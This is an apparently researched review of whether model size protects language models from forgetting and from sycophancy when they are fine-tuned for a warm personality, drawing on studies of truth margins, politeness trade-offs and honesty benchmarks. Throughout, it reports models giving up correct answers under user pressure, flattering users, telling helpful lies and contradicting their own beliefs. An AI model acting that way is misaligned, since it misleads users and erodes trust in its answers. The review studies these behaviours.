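A model can get worse at predicting web pages without giving more wrong answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured answers directly by giving the same multiple-choice questions to nearly 30 pairs of models, each made up of a model before and after further training. They counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before the training and wrong after. An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others ends up with the same score.

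The count needs a correction for guessing. Suppose that a test offers *k* options per question and that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there will be about one lucky one. If the model's accuracy is *a*, its lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the test. Some of these will turn into errors the second time, even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Harmon and colleagues estimate that share as

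*F*chance = [(1 − *a*before) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − *a*after)

and subtract it from the raw share of forgotten questions, treating any negative result as zero. For example, if accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, the raw share is 10%. The correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but that doesn't match its own formula.)

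The table shows the corrected results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, comparing each base model with the assistant Alibaba made from it by instruction tuning. The second row divides total forgetting by the share of questions the base model knew rather than guessed, estimated by the same reasoning about guesses.

| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions forgotten | 8.5% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
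| As a share of what the model knew | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Logic questions forgotten | 10.9% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Knowledge questions forgotten | 6.8% | 15.0% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

Total forgetting falls a little with size, and as a share of each model's initial knowledge, it falls by almost half. This is good evidence that larger models forget less, because the models belong to one generation and span a tenfold range of sizes. But the improvement is largest in logic, while forgetting in the knowledge group more than doubles between the smallest model and the largest. That group mixes general facts, reading comprehension and counting objects, so the increase may not reflect a loss of facts, but the totals still don't prove that larger models retain facts better.

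Another comparison is closer to personality tuning because it starts from models already trained as assistants and uses little data. The s1.1 models are Qwen2.5 assistants that other researchers trained further on a small set of worked reasoning examples. Forgetting affected 7.7% of all questions for the 7B model, 5.3% for the 14B model and 3.9% for the 32B model. In a group of questions about safety and truthfulness, which includes TruthfulQA, forgetting fell from 7.5% to 5.3% to 4.5% as model size increased. All three models gained more correct answers than they lost, so their overall accuracy went up.

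Some of this apparent forgetting is probably noise. The models generated their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently the second time. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly altered INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, but it still "forgot" 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. A smaller model is likely to be less confident in its answers and to change more of them by chance, and the correction covers only blind guesses. Part of larger models' advantage could therefore come from steadier answers rather than better memory.

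Larger models' advantage also varied with the type of training. When Alibaba continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models on computer code, forgetting showed no clear trend with size. It was 6.8% at 3B and 6.4% at 32B, with 7.6% and 8.0% at the sizes in between. For heavier reasoning training of finished assistants, Harmon and colleagues found no single factor, including size, that explained the results.

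### The alignment tax

Older research asked whether training a model to behave better also makes it less capable, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported the best-known result on how this tax varies with model size. After being trained to be helpful and harmless, the small models did worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions given without examples, and about as well as before when given a few worked examples first.

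Training on human preferences is closer to personality tuning than fine-tuning on emails or scientific papers is, because it shapes a model's manner as well as the content of its answers. It is also the clearest historical case of training that hurt small models but helped large ones. But the large models improved only when they were given no examples to follow, which suggests that they had become better at understanding what they were asked to do, not that they had gained knowledge. Harmon and colleagues interpret many of the gains from instruction tuning in the same way. Developers now give a personality to models that already follow instructions well, so little of this benefit may be left to offset any damage.

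### Why an early study found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting increased with model size. They trained four BLOOMZ models, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, on five writing tasks one after another, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. One task was empathetic dialogue, which makes this one of the few forgetting experiments to include anything like warmth. They tested the models after each task and averaged the relative fall in their scores. On MMLU, the average fall was 9.5% for the 1.1B model, 10.7% for the 1.7B, 14.6% for the 3B and 18.4% for the 7.1B.

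Luo and colleagues suggested that the stronger models had more accuracy to lose, and the scores support this. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. After Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, the smallest model's starting score was about 3% and the largest's about 11%, and both ended near zero. Because every model finished near the level of guessing, the test can't show which one was better protected.

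This explanation works less well for the reasoning tests, where the largest model fell by 9.9 points and the smallest by 5.4, although the largest still had a much higher final score. Harmon and colleagues treat the study as a sign that the effect of size depends on the kind of model and training.

Luo and colleagues also compared two 7B models, LLaMA and Alpaca, which is LLaMA after general instruction tuning. LLaMA's MMLU score fell by an average of 34.6% and Alpaca's by 18.1%, so earlier training made a large difference even though the models were the same size.

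*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting increases with the number of parameters fine-tuned. The experiments used only one model, Llama 2 7B chat, and varied the rank of the LoRA matrices from 8 to 256, which changed the number of added parameters that training could adjust. Because the size of the underlying model stayed the same, the result doesn't show that a 70B model forgets more than a 7B one.

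In Kalajdzievski's experiments, forgetting rose almost linearly with how well the model had learned the new text, regardless of rank. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models might forget more in some studies because they learn the new material better, but did not test this. A fair comparison of model sizes should therefore train all the models until they have learned the new material equally well, as Ibrahim and colleagues tried to do by matching the models' warmth.

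### Results from 2026

The advantage of size is less clear in newer models. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven assistants from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material. They used the same training configuration for every model and measured the changes on 28 benchmarks. The pattern of forgetting differed between families but did not consistently depend on size. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, while training on preferences with DPO caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities.

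This is strong counter-evidence because Thede and colleagues started, as personality tuning does, from finished assistants of a practical size. However, their definition of forgetting includes changes in wordiness and formatting as well as lost facts. For example, after legal training, the 80B Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4%, while its score for handling several languages fell by 16.4%. The loss of factual knowledge could therefore depend on model size even if overall forgetting does not.

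The choice of training settings may matter more. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step). The settings that scored best on the new task caused severe forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored only 1 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on a set of older abilities. They found the same pattern in a 14B model. This shows that a lower learning rate can largely avoid forgetting. Kalajdzievski had concluded that a given amount of learning brings an unavoidable amount of forgetting, but those experiments varied the rank and length of training, not the learning rate.

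The Oxford experiment used the same learning rate for every model size, which weakens its comparison between sizes. A 9-point difference from settings alone suggests how serious such a weakness can be. None of the experiments described here has shown a trend with size that persists when settings are tuned separately for each size.

Some forgetting may also come from how training adjusts token scores, and have little to do with a model's spare capacity. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others, so a token that never appears in the new data only has its score lowered. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to this drift in the output layer, in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Changing one training setting for that layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven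 setups where training was stable.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on which tokens the new data lacked. Warm conversations in English probably lack fewer common tokens than text in another language would. LoRA also normally leaves the output layer unchanged, and when Han and colleagues let LoRA change that layer, forgetting increased 23-fold. For both reasons, the four open models in the Oxford experiment, all trained with LoRA, may have avoided much of this kind of damage at every size.

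### How much forgetting can explain about personality

Almost all of these experiments trained models on tasks or subjects such as law, mathematics or code, and none set out to give a model a personality. A warm manner may take up much less of a model's capacity, since the model has already learned how friendly people write and has no new facts to store. Bethune and colleagues found that text very different from the pretraining data, such as mathematics problems, caused more forgetting than text similar to it. Friendly conversation is common on the web, so personality tuning may cause little forgetting in a model of any size.

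The Oxford results mostly fit this. Llama-8B, the only model whose MMLU score fell sharply, lost the least accuracy on plain questions, so lost knowledge was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. Lost knowledge also doesn't easily explain why a warm model's errors increased when the user sounded sad, because a fact erased by training should be missing regardless of the user's mood.

Spare room protects stored knowledge, but training can still stop a model from using it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied this by pretraining models on an artificial language whose rules were fully known, then fine-tuning them on sentences that no longer used some of those rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing patterns, but their internal representations of those patterns broke down only after much longer training. Warmth tuning is short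 (two passes through a few thousand replies in the Oxford experiment), so it is more likely to suppress correct answers than to erase them.

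## The case that larger models lose less because they hold true answers more firmly under pressure

A model can give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly if something in the conversation favours the wrong answer. This may happen less often when the model starts with a stronger preference for the true answer. De Marez and colleagues measured that preference in 56 open models and found that it grows with size, especially after instruction tuning. If the same is true of models with a trained personality, larger ones should lose fewer correct answers. Later studies support part of this argument but suggest that much of the benefit of size comes below about 10 billion parameters.

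### When a model gives up a true answer

The truth margin is the strength of a model's preference for a true answer over a false one when nobody is arguing for either:

*S*₀ = log *P*(true) − log *P*(false).

*P* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The margin is positive if the model prefers the truth, and its unit is the logit. Under some form of social pressure, the margin changes to *S*ₜ. Manipulation sensitivity is the size of that change, and a shift towards the false answer is called a push. The model's answer flips from true to false only if the push is larger than the original margin:

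*S*₀ − *S*ₜ > *S*₀.

Suppose a user insists on a wrong answer, and this cuts the true answer's lead over the wrong one by 3 logits in each of two models. Model A starts with a lead of 2, so it gives the true answer a probability of 88%. The pressure reduces the lead to −1 and the probability to 27%, and the model's answer flips. Model B starts with a lead of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. After the same pressure, its lead is 2 and its probability is 88%, so its answer stays the same. Model B would score as less sycophantic on a test that only counts flips, even though the user shifted both models by the same number of logits.

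### The 56-model experiment

De Marez and colleagues used questions from PlausibleQA, which pairs each question with several believable wrong answers. Each prompt offered the true answer and one wrong answer, and each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option. They filtered out questions that a model didn't seem to know, then added 13 kinds of social message.

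Eight of the messages endorsed the wrong answer. Averaged over all the models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's 46%, and a majority opinion 21%. A user who was very sure of the wrong answer flipped 47%, and one who was very unsure flipped 17%. An offer of money for the wrong answer flipped 33%. The other five messages gave only social context, such as the user being a child or a professor, and flipped fewer than 1%.

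The researchers then compared 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They scored each model by its flip rate under whichever message affected it most. Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the typical increase in flip rate after tuning was 42 percentage points, while the typical decrease was only 9 points. Further training can therefore make a small model much easier to sway.

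To see why size matters, the researchers compared the smallest and largest models in each family. The table shows the median changes in logits.

| Change from smallest to largest model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Resistance to the push (positive means a smaller push) | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin remaining under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

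The last row is not the exact sum of the other two because each figure is a separate median. Personality tuning usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, so the right-hand column is more relevant. In those models, the gain in margin is more than five times the gain from lower sensitivity. Larger instruction-tuned models also flipped less often, both on questions with small margins and on those with large margins. Among base models, the flip rate showed no clear trend with size.

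### How much protection a larger margin gives

A larger margin makes a model more robust only if the push toward a wrong answer doesn't grow in proportion. If training tripled every difference between a model's log-probabilities, a margin of 2 would become 6, but a push of 3 would become 9, so the answer would still flip.

De Marez and colleagues checked for this when they compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size. Tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75 logits, but it also increased sensitivity to pressure by 2.67. Because the tuned models' margins were 3.9 times as spread out as those of the base models, the researchers divided each model's figures by the standard deviation of its margins. The margin gain was then 1.10 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity shrank to 0.15, slightly in favour of the tuned models and too small to distinguish from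 zero. On this scale, instruction tuning made the models more confident in the truth without making them detectably harder to push.

On identical questions, the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%, a modest improvement given how much the median margin rose. The median can be a poor guide to the flip rate because only answers near the threshold are likely to change. When the pressure was a bribe, for example, tuning raised the typical margin but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it prevented 327 flips but caused 301 others.

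The researchers did not rescale the comparison between small and large models in this way, so part of the 7.68-logit gain may come from a wider spread of margins. However, the lower flip rates of the larger tuned models show that some of the protection is real.

### Earlier studies of size

Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are harder to sway. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. Gemma 3 4B chose the expert's wrong answer 79% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 94% at 1.5B to 69% at 7B and 36% at 14B.

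The rates fall steeply within single generations, but they include questions that the models couldn't answer even without the expert's claim. The smallest Qwen model got only 44% right without it, so part of the decline comes from larger models knowing more rather than resisting more. Size alone also doesn't guarantee firmness. GPT-4, which is probably far larger than any of these models, followed the expert 80% of the time even though it got 72% of the questions right without the claim.

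Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had one model recommend an answer and another model choose. Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and Falcon 40B often followed wrong advice, but they resisted it more on question sets where they scored well without advice. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to abandon an answer it strongly preferred at first. Yet according to De Marez and colleagues, the same study found that larger Llama 2 chat models were easier to influence than smaller ones. Some other early experiments found more sycophancy in larger models. Most of these studies didn't measure margins, so it is hard to tell whether the larger models held their answers less firmly or were pushed harder.

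### Where the benefit of size levels off

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested whether larger models also resist pressure when they have to write the answer themselves. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models about 42,000 short-answer factual questions and phrased the user's opinion in 21 ways. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, except for some larger ones that use only part of their parameters at a time.

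Larger models gave up fewer correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one. The improvement was strongest between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and levelled off after that. The models also gave up more correct answers on harder questions. In geography, they gave up 43% of their correct answers in the hardest group and 11% in the easiest, as one would expect if they hold easy facts more firmly.

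*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured margins and pushes directly in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its main experiment followed five groups of 7B and 8B models from pretraining to release. It then repeated part of that experiment on Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and on Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

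Larger base models did not hold true answers much more firmly than smaller ones, and typical margins stayed between 2 and 5 logits from 7B to 72B. Post-training, which covers instruction tuning and any later preference training, made a bigger difference. The 8B Llama assistant had a margin of 5.0 logits, compared with 3.5 for the 70B base model, when both answered in a plain format without chat markers.

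The push did not shrink with size either. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" moved the Llama models by 2 to 4 logits at both sizes. Among the Qwen assistants, its effect was largest at 32B and 72B. This conflicts with De Marez and colleagues' finding that larger tuned models were less sensitive. The results may differ because their study included models as small as 0.3B, so much of the improvement they measured could occur below 7B. That would also fit the levelling off that Seo and colleagues found.

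Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide better evidence for a benefit above 8B. They studied 741 versions of models from 30 training histories, saved at different points from early pretraining to release. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every version started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark.

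One of their tests used 240 factual claims, half of them true. The next table shows how much more often the models abandoned their answers after disagreement than after a neutral remark, in percentage points. Each cell lists the base model first, then the released model.

| Released model | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Instruct (7B and 32B) | 26 → 49 | 25 → 29 |
| OLMo-3 Think (7B and 32B) | 26 → 56 | 25 → 25 |
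| Tülu-3 (8B and 70B) | 13 → 23 | 23 → 15 |
| Meta's Llama Instruct (8B and 70B) | 13 → 37 | 23 → 11 |
| Hermes-3 (8B and 70B) | 13 → 31 | 23 → 26 |

Post-training made every smaller model yield more, by 10 to 30 points. In the larger models, its effect ranged from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise. Without post-training, the larger models had no such advantage, and the 70B Llama base model yielded more than the 8B one.

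This pattern gives some support to the view that larger models tolerate personality tuning better, because it comes from comparing the effects of further training at two sizes. But the five rows cover only two families of base models. Huang and Cai also warn that data, objectives and training length change along with size, so the difference may not be due to size. Because they planted wrong answers as often as right ones, some of the yielding they counted was a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

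### Pressure after the model has answered

The Oxford warmth experiment put the user's false belief in the same message as the question. In an ordinary chat, the user may object only after the model has answered, and a large margin seems to give less protection in that case. Yao and colleagues tested this by sending a second message that said "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. Their 7B and 8B assistants switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question.

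The assistants often changed even answers they had held very firmly. The OLMo-2 assistant changed every answer in the fifth it had held most firmly. Qwen2.5's assistant was the main exception, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers. If personality tuning makes a model more accommodating in long conversations, its margin on the original question may be a poor predictor of how much accuracy it will lose.

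Current large models can resist pressure much better. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, through three rounds of pushback with their reasoning modes switched off. The models conceded well-established facts in only 1.3% of conversations. On difficult logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and in 3.5% when they could. When the researchers let two of the models reason at length, neither gave in on any of the difficult puzzles.

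These results suggest that capable models rarely give up answers they can work out on their own. But Yang and colleagues did not vary model size, and newer training methods could explain the difference from the 7B and 8B models as well as size could.

Holding answers firmly can also make a model's mistakes harder to correct. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models accept suggestions from a user and from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% of the users' suggestions and 98% of the reliable sources' suggestions. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 21% and 27%, even though half of the suggestions in the comparison were correct. The researchers note that such differences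 could come from how strongly each model holds its initial answer. A firm model might therefore lose fewer correct answers to personality tuning but be harder to correct when the tuning causes an error.

### What this implies for personality tuning

None of these experiments trained a model to have a personality, so applying their results to personality tuning is an inference. Suppose warmth fine-tuning makes a user's false belief push the model 1 logit harder toward the wrong answer, whatever the model's size. The model will then also miss the questions whose margins lie between the old push and the new one. If a small model's margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10 logits and the push rises from 3 to 4, it will lose another 10% of its correct answers. A large model with margins spread evenly from 0 to 20 will lose another 5%.

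The advantage disappears if the push grows in proportion to the margins. In the same example, if the push on the large model rose from 6 to 8, that model would lose 10% of its correct answers, just as the small one does. No published study appears to have measured truth margins before and after personality tuning, so it is unclear which case is more realistic. Researchers could find out by applying the same formulas to warm and original versions of open models.

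The Oxford results only partly fit the inference. On otherwise plain questions, warmth fine-tuning made Llama-8B more sycophantic but not Llama-70B. However, Llama-70B was more sycophantic than Llama-8B before the fine-tuning, which one would not expect if its size had made it firmer. The fairly large Qwen-32B also lost the most accuracy when a sad user stated a false belief.

The 56-model experiment is also limited as evidence about warm assistants, because its multiple-choice format made every model choose between a true answer and a false one. A warm model can avoid the question, as in the Moon-landing example. Seo and colleagues removed the answer options but still asked for a single word or phrase, which leaves little room for evasion.

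The experiment also tested no models above 32 billion parameters, and the three later studies that compare larger models disagree about how much size helps. The experiment's comparison of base and tuned models covered only 87 different questions, all of which the models seemed able to answer correctly. Warmth may reduce accuracy more on questions that a model answers less reliably.

The most serious objection is that general instruction tuning is a poor stand-in for warmth fine-tuning. Instruction tuning usually teaches a model to give correct and useful answers as well as to sound like an assistant, so unsurprisingly it often increases the truth margin. Warmth fine-tuning teaches a model to reassure people and validate their feelings. It could reduce the margin, increase the push or both, and the effect might be stronger in a larger model if it learns the new manner more thoroughly.

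## The case that larger models lose as much or more because they learn social trade-offs better

Training a model to sound warm may also make it soften the truth, even if every reply in the training data is accurate. People often soften the truth to be kind, so human writing links warmth with hedging, reassurance and white lies. A larger model predicts human writing better and may therefore learn this link more precisely. If so, larger models would lose at least as much accuracy as smaller ones.

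There is good evidence that people trade truth for kindness, and some evidence that larger models reproduce this trade-off more closely. There is less direct support for the claim that a warm manner also leads to softening facts, and the Oxford results don't show the relationship between model size and accuracy loss that the argument predicts.

### How people weigh truth against kindness

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) describe the human trade-off mathematically. Suppose Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann wants to inform Bob, to make him feel good, and to come across as a decent person. The value to her of a remark *w* about a poem of true quality *s* is

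*U*(*w*) = *ω*inf × ln *P*(*s* | *w*) + *ω*soc × *E*[*V* | *w*] + *ω*pres × ln *P*(*φ* | *w*) − *C*(*w*).

- *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability that Bob gives to the poem's true quality after hearing the remark.
- *E*[*V* | *w*] is the quality that Bob then expects his poem to have, on a scale of zero to three hearts.
- *φ* is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty), and *P*(*φ* | *w*) is the probability that he sees it.
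- *C*(*w*) is the cost of a longer remark.
- The three *ω* weights show how much Ann cares about each goal, and they add up to 1.

Ann chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(*αU*), so a higher *α* makes her pick the best remark more consistently.

Suppose the poem deserves no hearts. The table below uses invented figures for Bob's beliefs, but Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54, rounded) for people trying to be both informative and kind. The table leaves out the penalty for longer remarks.

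| Remark | Informing Bob | Making him feel good | Seeming honest and kind | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | ln 0.80 = −0.22 | 0.2 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | −1.68 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | 1.6 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 | −1.15 |
| "It was amazing" | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | 2.7 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | −2.60 |

Ann would call the poem terrible if she cared only about informing Bob, and amazing if she cared only about his feelings. "It wasn't terrible" has the highest total across all three goals, and she would choose it about 82% of the time with *α* set to 3.

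To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what a speaker would say in situations like this one. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants favoured evasive remarks such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices, and a version without the third goal explained 92%. When the speaker's aim changed from informing to being kind, the estimated weight on the listener's feelings rose from 0.02 to 0.31, and the weight on information fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

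This is good evidence that kindness makes people less direct, but it concerns opinions about someone's work. A user who asks for the capital of Australia has no feelings at stake. The argument therefore applies best to users who are upset or have already stated a false belief. It doesn't easily explain why the Oxford warm models also made more errors on plain questions.

Assistants also learn from people's choices between pairs of replies, and these choices show a weaker preference for kindness over truth than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) graded how validating the replies were in three large collections of such choices. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

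The preference for validation was often strongest when the user was right. There were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point difference in favor of validation in Chatbot Arena when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. But in Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less validating reply to such claims. A model could learn to flatter from some of these preferences, but they don't consistently favor flattery.

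### Do larger models copy the human trade-off more closely?

The most direct evidence that larger models learn social trade-offs better comes from Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. They gave language models the same kind of scenario that Yoon and colleagues had given people, with the same eight possible remarks. They then used a rank correlation to compare how often models and people chose each remark. The correlation is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

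| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The larger model resembles people far more closely than the smaller one, and most of the resemblance is already present in the base model. That fits the idea that models learn the trade-off from human writing during pretraining. Both models belong to the same generation, so fewer other differences than usual could explain the gap.

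However, the 8B models often failed to do the multiple-choice task at all, so their low scores may partly reflect trouble with the format. Size and general ability also don't explain every result. GPT-4o scored 0.75, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another leading model of the time, scored only 0.41.

Zhao and Hawkins also found that when asked only to be informative about a poor performance, people often said that it "was bad", while large models sometimes softened their remarks too much. This tendency could make warmth training more harmful. But the models differed in how they behaved when given no goal. GPT-4o's choices were then almost identical to its choices when asked to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.31 for the goal of being kind.

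The Oxford results for both sizes of Llama 3.1 and for GPT-4o are rough evidence against this argument. If a better grasp of human politeness made warmth training more harmful, a user's sadness should have added most to the larger models' accuracy losses. Instead, it added almost twice as many percentage points to Llama-8B's loss as to Llama-70B's, and it slightly reduced GPT-4o's. Llama-8B was also the worst of the three at matching people's choices, though three models are too few to settle the matter.

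### What happens when a model is told to be kind or helpful

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the weights in the polite-speech formula for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A prompt could change these weights sharply. When the prompt asked for an assistant whose goal was to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the models put less weight on information and more on appearing kind. The shifts were larger than in people with the same goals.

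The change was largest between models that answered immediately and models that could reason briefly first. Murthy and colleagues describe this pattern as a signature of sycophancy, because the models put effort into seeming kind but gave little weight to information or to the listener's actual feelings. This suggests that extra reasoning can make a model pursue a social goal more fully. But when no goal was stated, reasoning instead raised *φ* by about 0.2, towards honesty.

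They also trained eight versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on human or synthetic preferences. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, which suggests that even a short round of personality tuning could alter them. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the preference data or training method. Because the two models are nearly the same size, the experiment does not test the effect of scale.

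Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, studied a related trade-off. A model played a tour guide who knew how much each colour and pattern added to a mushroom's taste. It could tell a tourist one thing before the tourist chose a mushroom. If spots were worth 1 point, "Spots are +2" would be false but might still lead the tourist to the best mushroom. The researchers scored each remark as

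*U* = *λ* × helpfulness + (1 − *λ*) × honesty,

where helpfulness is how good a choice the tourist is likely to make, and honesty is 1 for a true remark and −1 for a false one. They estimated *λ* from each model's choices. The next table shows how often four of the models gave true and helpful remarks. Each cell gives the rate for immediate answers first, then the rate when the model wrote out its reasoning.

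| Model | True remarks | Helpful remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 90% → 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% |

GPT-4 almost always found a remark that was both true and useful. The weaker models more often gave up one for the other, and reasoning made Mixtral tell many more helpful lies. In this task, then, greater capability reduced the conflict between truth and usefulness.

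A second test removed that option by making the model either say a given remark or stay silent. With reasoning and a neutral prompt, 94% of the remarks GPT-4 Turbo agreed to make were true. When the prompt put the tourist's enjoyment first and added "You are allowed to lie", the figure fell to 44%. The Llama and Mixtral models didn't respond consistently to such instructions.

The stronger model was therefore honest by default but better at abandoning honesty when asked. If warmth fine-tuning works like an instruction to put feelings first, it could do more damage to a model that follows such instructions well. If it changes only the tone, the stronger model should stay honest by default. The mushroom experiment can't show which is true, and it measures helpfulness by good choices rather than kindness.

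### Early evidence that sycophancy grows with size

The idea that larger models flatter more predates most of today's models. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy increased with size in Anthropic's models, up to 52 billion parameters. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported results for Google's PaLM models on the same questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The models repeated the user's opinion 19.8% more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and a further 10% more often at 540 billion. Instruction tuning also increased sycophancy, by 26% in the smallest model.

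Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the trend, but suggested that larger models might be better at recognising which option matched the user's opinion. That would fit the view that better learners pick up more social context. But these questions have no correct answers, so agreeing with the user doesn't reduce accuracy.

They therefore added a test with false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When nobody endorsed the sums, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When a supposed mathematics professor agreed with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too, so being larger gave a model little protection, even on arithmetic it could do.

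Later results are mixed. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that when models were challenged after answering, sycophancy did not fall with size in the Llama 2 family and rose with size in the Qwen family. But according to Yao and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing between deferring to claims in the prompt and giving up an answer after the user objects. All the base models they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources, which suggests that models learn from human writing whom to believe. Giving up an answer after an objection was much rarer in base models and appeared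 mainly after post-training.

Even the first behaviour is only partly social, because some of the apparent deference is just a tendency to repeat a recently mentioned letter. A sentence that merely mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", moved the models at least half as far towards it as a professor's endorsement did.

The effect of a user's claim also didn't grow steadily with size among Yao and colleagues' larger models, and other recent studies found that larger instruction-tuned models abandon fewer correct answers. The trend in PaLM is therefore a poor guide to how current models handle facts.

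### Larger models know more but are not more honest

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 27 models lie, which it defines as contradicting their own stated beliefs under pressure. Models trained with more compute tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87 between compute and accuracy) but lie more often (−0.60 between compute and honesty). Compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and it rises with both model size and the amount of training text. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

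This is the strongest evidence here that scale alone doesn't keep a model truthful, but the negative correlation probably overstates the danger. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, and a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, so small models may score higher because they know less. Larger models are also better at following instructions, including those that call for a false statement. Ren and colleagues attribute good honesty scores to developers' design choices and fine-tuning, not just to general capability. The models come from several companies, and none of this measures the effect of giving a model a personality.

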